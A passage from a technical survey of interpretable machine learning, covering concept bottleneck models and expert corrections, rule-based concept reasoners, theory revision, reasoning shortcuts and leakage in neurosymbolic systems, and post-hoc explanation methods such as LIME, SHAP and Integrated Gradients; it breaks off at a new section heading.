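Everybody knows the rule for addition. A radiologist may not be able to write down a full rule for grading arthritis, but can name the things that matter, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models around such lists. The model first estimates a set of concepts c from the input x, then predicts the answer y from those estimates alone:

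x → c → y

One function, g, performs the first step, and another, f, performs the second. Building the model requires training examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and two kinds of loss. The concept loss measures how far g's estimates are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far f's prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. *Independent* training fits f to the true concept labels and g separately to the images. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, mistakes included. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

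task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where a larger λ holds the concepts closer to their labels.

They tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee models estimated ten concepts and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird models estimated 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is red, and then chose among 200 species. The knee figures below are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake, in grades.

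| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Adding the concept layer did not make predictions worse on the knee task, and made them only slightly worse on the bird task. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the same concepts from the ordinary networks after training, by fitting a simple linear predictor to their internal activity. This predictor got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the concept layer. They point out that even when such a predictor works, it does not show how to change one concept inside the network without changing the rest.

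How much a person can read after the concept layer depends on f. In the bird models, f was a single layer of weights, which people can inspect much as they would a logistic regression. In the knee models, f was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could see which concepts the model had found but not how it combined them. DeepProbLog's trace does show how it combines symbols to reach an answer.

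### Correcting the concepts

If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image, they can overwrite that value and let f recompute the grade. Researchers call this a test-time intervention, and we call it a correction here.

Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with a program that replaced the model's concept estimates with the true values from the dataset, so no doctor or birdwatcher took part. In the knee task, the program replaced concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate data. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, it replaced groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had replaced several groups.

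These results probably overstate how well the method works. Radiologists use the knee concepts directly when they assign the grade, so the true concept values reveal much of the answer. In the bird data, the researchers gave every bird the attributes that most birds of its species have. A "corrected" wing colour therefore describes the typical crow, not the one in the photograph, and someone would have to know the species to supply it reliably. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

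Corrections did not always help, even with a perfect expert. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its estimates with the truth slightly increased the error. With so little weight on the concept labels, the values in the layer had drifted from the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to use the drifted values. (Extra information hidden in a concept's value is called leakage, which the next section covers.) *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets, warns that its results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

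The training method also affects how much corrections help. Independent training gave the lowest error on the knee task once all ten concepts were correct, because f had been trained on true concept values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods, because f had not been trained on g's mistakes. A hospital would therefore need to know how often its doctors would make corrections before choosing a method. Replacing the three-layer f with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, made corrections less effective on the knee task, although accuracy before corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

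An expert's time is limited, so it also matters which concepts to ask about. Asking about a concept wastes that time if the network has already predicted it correctly or if the final prediction hardly depends on it. Koh and colleagues suspected that many of their randomly chosen questions about birds were irrelevant to the photograph. They left open whether a model should choose each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be for that case.

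Later work found that a correction can also achieve little because most concept layers estimate each concept separately from the image. If a person marks a pedestrian as present, such a model's estimate for "danger in front" does not change. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-CMR, which estimates a few concepts from the image and derives the others from them through learned rules. A correction to one concept then spreads to those that depend on it. In the paper's simulations, corrections raised concept accuracy far more in H-CMR than in models that estimate concepts separately, and at least as much as in two other designs that link concepts.

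In a model like this, the natural concepts to ask an expert about first are those from which others follow. But the same links would spread an expert's mistake, and these simulations also used the true values, so they did not test the effect of such mistakes.

A correction leaves g and f unchanged, so the radiologist will have to repeat it on the next X-ray with the same kind of flaw. The hospital could save the corrections and use them as labels to retrain g, but g is an ordinary network, so nobody could predict what else retraining would change.

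### Rules that a person can add or restrict

Experts can make their input last by putting it into the rules that connect concepts to answers. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaces f with a readable rulebook and a neural network that chooses from it. Each rule lists the concepts that must be present or absent. The model, called a Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns both the rules and when to use them during training.

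Suppose a model must decide whether a picture shows an apple, and its rulebook contains "red and not square" and "green and not square". The selector, the network that chooses between rules, assigns weights based on the picture, giving 0.9 to the red rule and 0.1 to the green rule. If the concept estimates imply a probability of 0.81 that the red rule is true and 0.05 that the green rule is true, the model's answer is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.73.

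The selector takes the whole picture as input, not only the concepts, so CMR can do well even when the list of concepts is incomplete. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the birds, where it gives AUC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Best plain concept layer | CMR | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 97.4 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Digit sums without the concepts "0" and "1" | 77.6 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
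| Celebrity faces | 50.4 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Reviews | 83.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Birds | 63.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

The second row also shows the weakness of the design. A plain concept layer with no concept for 0 or 1 has trouble telling those digits apart. CMR scored 17 points higher, and the selector is the only part of it that could have supplied the missing information. In those cases, part of the reason for the answer lies in how the selector chose a rule, and nobody can read how it made that choice.

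In the extreme case, the rules could be meaningless. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any yes-or-no classifier with three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector can produce a "yes" by picking the first rule and a "no" by picking whichever of the others is false, so it can give any answer while appearing to follow a rule. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the concepts present in the examples they are used for.

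The rulebook lets software check whether a statement holds no matter which rule the selector picks. In a version trained on faces with twelve concepts, every rule for "wavy hair" that could be true included "not bald", so the model could not predict wavy hair for anyone it had recognised as bald. This guarantee depends on the network's estimates of the concepts, so the model could still predict wavy hair for a bald person if the network missed the baldness.

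In *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, Debot and Marra list three changes people can make to the rulebook: adding a rule, forbidding a concept in a rule, and forcing a concept into a rule. The design implies that these changes offer very different amounts of control.

- Forcing a concept into every rule is the strongest. If the concept is absent, the answer is "no" whatever the selector does.
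- An added rule has an effect only if the selector learns to choose it.
- Forbidding a concept is weaker than it sounds. Debot and Marra suggest it for removing bias, but a selector that sees the whole picture could still choose rules according to a person's sex after someone had removed sex from all of them.

People make these changes during training. A rule added afterwards would sit unused until somebody retrained the selector to pick it.

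The main test of adding rules used digit sums. Debot and colleagues made the rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules, so training filled it with wrong ones. Partway through, they added some correct rules by hand. In every run, the selector learned to use them, and the rules the model had already learned became correct too. After they added "3 and 5 make 8", for example, a learned rule for 8 became "4 and 4". The edit thus survived further training and helped correct other rules, which neither the asthma edit nor the Door Corridor edit had been shown to do. But this was an easy case, because the added rules agreed with the data. If a doctor added "asthma raises the risk" to a model trained on the pneumonia records, the rule would contradict the data, and training would push the selector to avoid it.

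H-CMR allows the same kinds of changes to the rules that link concepts to each other. On digit sums, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that defined 18 of the concepts in terms of the other 10. The model then stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels, because a label on a derived concept could also train the concepts that defined it, much as labels on sums train digit recognition in DeepProbLog. Here too, the researchers wrote the rules and knew they were correct.

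### Letting the data revise an expert's rules

Experts' rules are often incomplete or partly wrong. *Theory revision*, a field that goes back to the 1980s, studies how to make small changes to such rules so that they fit the data better. Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues extended theory revision to systems like DeepProbLog with a method called NeTheR (*Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, 2026).

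In their illustration, the task is to find photographs that Alice or Bob took of a bird or a fish, leaving out any by Alice that show a flying animal. The data records the photographer and whether the animal has hollow bones or gills. An expert writes:

(Alice or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills)

This misses penguins, which do not have hollow bones, and ignores the restriction on Alice. NeTheR can delete a condition, add one based on the recorded data, or add a *neural concept*, a new symbol whose value a neural network computes from the photograph. Here it might change "Alice" to "Alice and not hollow bones", and add a neural concept beside "hollow bones or gills" that comes to respond to wings.

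Trying a neural concept in every possible place would mean training a network for each, so NeTheR estimates the benefit first. For each place in the formula, it finds the examples whose classification a change there could affect. It then calculates the F1 score if the new concept got all of those examples right, and if it got them all wrong. In an example with ten photographs, the expert's formula scores 0.55. Adding a neural concept in one position could change the score to anything between 0.50 and 0.86, while the best change that uses only recorded data is certain to raise it to 0.77. If a new network is estimated to score halfway between its worst and best cases, its expected score is about 0.68, and NeTheR chooses the change that uses recorded data. If earlier networks have scored four-fifths of the way from worst to best, the expected score is about 0.79, and NeTheR trains the network.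 The full calculation also accounts for how uncertain the gain is. NeTheR keeps a change only if it improves the score on held-out data, and stops when it finds nothing better or has made a set number of changes.

Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine datasets in two experiments. In one, they generated 216 target formulas and deleted parts of each to create imperfect starting rules. In the other, they started from a decision tree learned from the data. No expert wrote any of the starting rules in either experiment. The table shows the average change in F1 from the starting rules, for NeTheR and for a CMR that began with the same rules and could learn twenty more.

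| Dataset | NeTheR, damaged formula | CMR, damaged formula | NeTheR, learned tree | CMR, learned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sales | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Animals | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Faces | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Birds | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Skin lesions | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Everyday objects | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
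| Music | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Time-series patterns | +0.07 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Star brightness | +0.08 | +0.12 | −0.10 | +0.12 |

NeTheR was designed for rules that are nearly right but missing a few pieces, and it improved such damaged formulas on all nine datasets. When it started from learned trees, it improved results on the six image datasets and worsened them on the other three. The neural concepts caused the decline. On the image data, they started from a network already trained to process images, and they raised F1 by an average of 0.04 across both experiments. On the music and time series, they were trained from scratch, and they raised F1 by 0.14 on the data NeTheR used to choose its changes but lowered it by 0.07 on new data. Deleting conditions and adding ones based on recorded data brought small gains in both groups.

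An expert who gets the revised rules back can see where each neural concept appears and what it could affect, but not what it detects. Bocklandt and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the meaning of individual concepts for better predictions. The examples a concept was trained on give some indication of what it detects, and they suggest using these in future to make concepts more recognisable. For now, the expert faces a smaller version of the Door Corridor problem, with a few unnamed symbols among many named ones.

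NeTheR scores every change by how well the rules fit the data. Given the pneumonia records and a doctor's rule that asthma raises the risk of death, it could improve its score by deleting the asthma condition. People can mark parts of the rules as fixed, and a doctor would need to do this wherever the data is misleading. Bocklandt and colleagues did not test NeTheR with correct rules and misleading data.

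## When the symbols do not mean what their names say

Anyone who edits a rule relies on its symbols meaning what their names say. An expert who changes a rule about red lights, for example, assumes that the symbol "red light" is true exactly when there is a red light. Training may not enforce that meaning, because it rewards correct answers, and a network can often reach those with symbols that don't match their names.

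### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case. A network labels three images of handwritten digits, and the only training signal is that the first two labels must add up to the third. If the images show 2, 3 and 5, the correct labels satisfy the rule. But a network that labels every image 0 also satisfies it, whatever the images show, because 0 + 0 = 0. Both networks give the rule a probability of 1 and so have a loss of 0, which means training does not favor the correct one. Training may well produce the all-zero network first, because giving every image the same label is easier to learn than recognizing digits.

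Training the network on the sums helps, but does not always ensure that it reads each digit correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with two training pairs: a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more pairs rules this out. Two 5s that add up to 10 force the network to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4 to reach 9. A 5 and a 3 that add up to 8 then force it to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2 to reach 5.

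A solution like the first one is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the rules give right answers even though the learned symbols do not have their intended meanings. Checking the answers cannot expose it, even on new images, as long as those images resemble the training data.

Like the four-pair example, the digit-addition system in the previous section was safe from shortcuts because its data included doubles of every digit and one network read each image separately. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested how much the separate reading matters. They trained DeepProbLog repeatedly on all hundred pairs of digits until they had 30 runs that fitted the data almost perfectly. The system learned a shortcut in 29 of the 30 runs when the network took in both images at once, and in none when it read each image separately.

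### Editing the rule for red lights

Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, but its network turns on "red light" for either one and never turns on "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should. An expert then adapts the model for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Under the new rule, the ambulance stops in an emergency only if "pedestrian" is true.

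| In front of the vehicle | Symbol turned on | Original rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go |
| Red light | "red light" | stop | go |
| Pedestrian | "red light" | stop | go |
| Both | "red light" | stop | go |

In this hypothetical example, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though the expert's rule is correct and the program applies it exactly. The same mismatch between a symbol's name and its meaning would undermine a formal safety check. Software could prove that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not protect anyone because this network never sets "pedestrian" to true.

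The edit takes effect, which is the first of the five tests. It also covers the cases meant, since the ambulance does cross red lights. It would not cover them under another shortcut, in which the network swapped the two symbols, because the ambulance would then stop at red lights and drive at pedestrians. Under both shortcuts, the edit fails to leave other cases alone, because it changes how the ambulance responds to people in the road.

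The expert also cannot predict what the ambulance will do on a street, only what the program will do with a given set of symbols. Further training leaves the written rule in place but can change the symbols beneath it. More training on ordinary driving does not penalize the shortcut, and new tasks can spread it. In an example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a network that later learns about stop signs may merge them with red lights as well.

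### Counting the shortcuts

People can work out how many shortcuts a task allows before they train anything. Suppose the training data covers every situation and the network is free to mistake any situation for any other. If n situations call for the same answer, the network can report each of them as any of the n without changing that answer, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying over all the answers, and leaving out the one correct reading, Marconato and colleagues get

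number of shortcuts = Π n_y^(n_y) − 1

where n_y is the number of situations with answer y. This counts only shortcuts that always report a given situation in the same way. In the driving example, one situation calls for "go" and three call for "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts.

The formula also shows how the expert could have made the ambulance safe. Suppose the training data gives the right action for every scene, both in ordinary driving and in an emergency. The two answers, in that order, are "go, go" for an empty road, "stop, go" for a red light alone, and "stop, stop" for both situations with a pedestrian. Only the two pedestrian situations remain interchangeable, which leaves 2² − 1 = 3 shortcuts. All three get "pedestrian" right and are wrong only about whether there is also a red light. So an expert who changes the rule can repair the symbol the new rule depends on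 by retraining the network on matching examples.

Real tasks allow far more shortcuts. For BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions, Marconato and colleagues give a count that is more than 900 digits long. The count depends on the rules, the situations the training data covers, the training objective and the design of the network, and changing any of these can remove shortcuts. For instance, a network that reads digits can be redesigned to read each one separately.

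For probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, a shortcut count of zero guarantees that a network that fits the data perfectly has learned the right symbols, provided that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the answer. A large count does not mean that training will find a shortcut. The count is hard to compute. The overview describes a tool, *countrss*, that estimates it by turning the task into a logical formula and approximately counting the formula's solutions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast on every task unless P = NP.

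### Concept labels, extra tasks and uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to train the network with labels for some of the symbols. Marconato and colleagues tried this on a version of digit addition that uses only 16 of the hundred possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network can get the sums of all the even pairs right while misreading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7. For example, 4 + 8 becomes 5 + 7, which is still 12. In principle, labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough to determine all the others. The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog, in per cent.

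| Added to training | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward for using all ten digits | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Both, and a penalty for images it cannot redraw | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The third row is the most worrying because the sums are almost perfect, yet the network hardly ever identifies a digit correctly. The second row shows that ruling out shortcuts in theory does not guarantee that training will find the correct solution. The combination in the fourth row also worked for a second neurosymbolic system, which reached 98.6 on digits, but a third system never got above 61.5 with any combination.

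Like labels, a second task can help a network learn the intended meaning of its symbols. In another experiment, the networks learned from three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Given only the sums, DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits. A network can get every sum right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Given only the products, DeepProbLog scored 37.6. Given both, it scored 99.8, because the misreading that fits the sums turns 0 × 2 = 0 into 1 × 1 = 1. Outside arithmetic, it is hard to find a second task that separates the right symbols and to collect answers for it.

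The remedies helped less on the dashcam images. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training it with labels for all 21 concepts raised the concept score to only 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, especially those for turning left. Marconato and colleagues also note that, in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, since a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong.

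Newer methods try to learn more from each label. One stores a few labelled examples of every concept and classifies a new image by how close its internal representation is to theirs. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that, with one labelled example per concept, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd digits and from 25% to 94% on the logic puzzle Kand-Logic. It only works if images of the same concept have similar representations, which is more likely for digits than for pedestrians in traffic. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that the method needs a new hand-made loss for every task. According to the overview, nothing researchers have tried on the dashcam images removes all the shortcuts.

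If shortcuts remain, it helps to know which symbols they affect. A method called *bears* trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for giving the symbols different meanings. One network might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. If the task leaves only one possible meaning for "green light", all the networks will give it that meaning. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence for "pedestrian" and "red light" and high confidence for "green light", and it requires no concept labels. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. An expert could check these confidence scores before editing a rule, and people can save effort by labelling the least certain concepts first.

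A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, and the images show 1 and 0. Reading them as 0 and 1 gives the same answer, so a network that has no way to determine which reading is right should give each a probability of one half. But most of these systems predict each digit independently. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four combinations get a probability of one quarter, including "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", which give the wrong answer. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards one confident reading, which may be wrong. NeSyDM, a newer system, also uses a single network but avoids this problem by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

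An expert who discovers a shortcut may be able to fix it by renaming symbols. Exchanging the names works if the network has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", but not if it has merged them, because renaming cannot recover the difference. The problem is worse when a model learns its rules as well as its symbols, as CMR does, because errors in the rules and the symbols can then cancel out. The overview reports that concept labels can make the concepts of such models accurate without producing the right rules.

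### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes, whereas a shortcut gives a symbol the wrong meaning. Leakage happens in concept layers because the values are usually numbers, which can encode more than "yes" or "no".

Suppose a knee model outputs 0.90 for "bone spur" when the arthritis is mild and 0.99 when it is severe. A doctor would read both values as meaning that there is a spur. But the part of the model that predicts the arthritis grade is trained on these values, and it can learn to infer severity from the difference between them. The grade is then right for a reason that isn't in the list of concepts. A doctor who sets the value to 1 to confirm the spur also unknowingly signals that the case is severe. Editing the model has the same problem, because raising the weight on "bone spur" also raises the weight on the hidden severity.

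Leakage may be why replacing predicted concept values with true ones slightly increased the error of one of Koh and colleagues' knee models. But that increase measures the harm to corrections rather than the amount of hidden information, and concepts with wrong meanings could also cause it. A more direct test is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the model predicts the grade and measure how much accuracy falls. This would still overstate the leakage a little, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concepts.

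Written rules give some protection. In DeepProbLog, a person supplies the rule for addition, so no component after the network can learn to decode information hidden in the probabilities. Shortcuts can still arise under the rules as written.

### Whether a name tells anyone anything

John Wentworth has argued that names play no part in how such models work. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* begins with a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings would leave the model's behavior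 unchanged, but a reader would no longer know what the model is about.

For Wentworth, understanding a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Someone checking whether a variable named "tree" tracks trees faces the same problem as someone studying an unnamed unit in a neural network. The name may even do harm by making people think they have already solved the problem, as in the ambulance example. The sixteen unnamed symbols of the Door Corridor agent were awkward to work with, but nobody could have thought they already understood them.

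A commenter on the essay agreed with the point but thought the title went too far. The commenter argued that a model with 5 variables is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, whether or not the variables have names, but that nobody can understand either model if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter doubted that the gap would usually be so large, because a model can be that small only when people already understand the process well or the data is too noisy to support more detail.

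A more practical reply is that people can test whether a named symbol matches its name. Someone can collect pictures of pedestrians at green lights, run the network on them and count how often "pedestrian" turns on. Pictures of pedestrians at red lights would not work, because a symbol that merged pedestrians with red lights would turn on just as a correct one would. With an ordinary network, the tester must first find out where, if anywhere, it represents pedestrians. Marra and colleagues make a similar case for keeping the symbols explicit while the model runs, so that people can inspect and correct them. Wentworth is right that a symbol's name is no evidence of its meaning, but people can use the name to decide what to check. They still need labelled examples to check it.

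### Repairing a model through its explanations

Even a model with accurate symbols can rely on the wrong ones. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, studied this fault with computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Their smaller dataset has three classes. Pictures in the first contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in the training pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures. A model that learns to look for gray does well in training but worse on the test. The second class has a similar misleading cue, the material of a small sphere, and the third has none.

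The neurosymbolic model first lists each object in a picture with its shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network then picks the class from this list. People can read the list but not the second network's reasoning, so the researchers used a post-hoc method that scores how much each attribute contributed to the answer. A person who sees a high score for "gray" can object to it, and the model is then retrained with an added penalty for conflicting with that objection. This is called *explanatory interactive learning*.

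People can also give feedback to an ordinary image network, but only about places in the picture. A heat map might show that the network used the cube, which is the right object, but not whether the cube's shape or colour mattered, and a person cannot object to a colour by marking a region. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The validation pictures contain the same traps as the training pictures, and the test pictures do not.

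| Model | Validation, 3 classes | Test, 3 classes | Test, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network after feedback on regions | 99.7 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Neurosymbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Neurosymbolic model after feedback on attributes | 100.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 |

The traps also lowered the neurosymbolic model's accuracy, though by less, and feedback on its attributes recovered about half of the loss. The feedback came from a program simulating a user who knew the true rule for every class and supplied it for the training pictures. The result shows that the model can learn from correct feedback, but not whether a person could provide it.

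A second experiment used one general rule, closer to what an expert might actually offer: never use gray. The penalty was

λ × Σ (∂ Σₖ log yₖ / ∂ gray)²

where yₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the outer sum runs over the training pictures and the gray inputs for their objects, and λ sets the strength. It is small when changing an object's grayness would barely change the predictions. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. Over all three classes, however, it rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. A gain of 30 points in one class should have raised the average by 10, so the other two classes must have lost about 13 points each. Results varied a lot between runs, but on these averages the edit took effect and did not leave other cases alone. Nobody could have predicted that from the rule, which mentions only a colour that should not matter to any class.

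Feedback of this kind assumes that the symbol "gray" stands for the colour gray. Stammer and colleagues made sure of that by training the first network on labelled objects. When a symbol is wrong, an explanation can still help people notice. If the car stops for a pedestrian and the explanation is "red light", anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake. Editing a written rule changes the model's behaviour from the next picture onwards, but changing what a symbol means requires retraining the network that supplies it.

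An expert can turn such an objection into a logical constraint that applies to every picture. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian appears at a green light, the network can no longer report a red light without breaking the rule, so "pedestrian" is the only symbol left that explains why the car should stop. This works only if the training data contains such scenes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* automates the search for constraints, adding them one at a time until only the intended meanings remain. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. The support for this kind of repair is mainly theoretical for now, and the overview lists no test of hand-added constraints on the standard benchmarks. Adding constraints also cannot help with digit addition, because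 any further constraint would change what addition means.

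## Explaining a trained network from its inputs and outputs

The models in the last three sections all had a readable part, such as a rule or a named concept. Most trained networks have none, but people can still change a network's input, see how the output changes, and build an explanation from many such trials. Nearly all the methods in this section work this way, and none of them changes the network.

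### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small surrogate that only has to be right for similar inputs. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its answer for one post, LIME goes through these steps:

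1. Make thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Ask the classifier for its probability of "Atheism" on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model g, which adds up one number per word, by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the classifier. Only a few words, say ten, may have a number other than zero.

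The ten numbers are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues also ran LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They acknowledge that it can fail when the model's behaviour is far from linear even among similar inputs, since no linear formula fits there. LIME can also miss the reason for a prediction if it varies the wrong parts of the input. For example, greying out patches of a photograph will not reveal that a network labelled it "retro" because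 of its sepia tint.

### Dividing the credit among features

LIME's weighting of copies is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced it with a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average one. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S have the values seen in this case and the others vary. The score of feature i is

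φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i becomes known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average effect of revealing feature i, over every order in which someone could reveal the features.

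A model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is small enough to work through by hand.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the case to explain. With nothing known, the average output is ¾. It is 1 if only feature 1 is known, 1¼ if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. Revealing feature 1 first adds ¼, and feature 2 then adds nothing. In the other order, feature 2 adds ½ and feature 1 subtracts ¼. Averaging the two orders gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of ¼, which sum to the difference between this row's output of 1 and the average of ¾.

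Yet whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever feature 2 is. Anyone who took a score of 0 to mean "does not matter" would therefore get the features' importance backwards. SHAP's calculation is correct, because feature 1's two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using average predictions for v, and propose "corrected" scores based on which features guarantee the answer. For example, if a set of features is worth 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

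Lundberg and Lee argue for the formula on the grounds that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. A missing feature scores 0. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. However, the proof holds for any choice of v, so it cannot settle the dispute over which v to use.

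Exact scores also take a lot of computation. The 46 features of the additive pneumonia model have about 70 trillion subsets, so in practice software samples some of them and usually treats the features as independent. It then fills in the unknown features with values from other patients, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. For an additive model without pair terms, this shortcut doesn't distort the scores, which are the heights of the graphs.

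### Following the gradient

A network's gradient gives the slope of its output with respect to each input, and software can compute it in one backward pass. This requires access to the network's weights, which LIME and SHAP do not need, but the gradient still describes only how the output responds to the input. The slopes can be drawn over an image as a *saliency map*, where the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the prediction most.

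A slope can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose the output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the output would be 0 without x. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

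With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole of the output. Like SHAP scores, these scores always add up to the difference between the prediction for the input and the prediction for the baseline. Another method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for several noisy copies of a picture.

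The user chooses the baseline, which for pictures is often a black image. A black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores 0 even if the network depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that several sets of axioms lead to the straight-line formula, which strengthens the case for it. But each proof assumes a particular kind of path from the start.

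### Imitating the whole network

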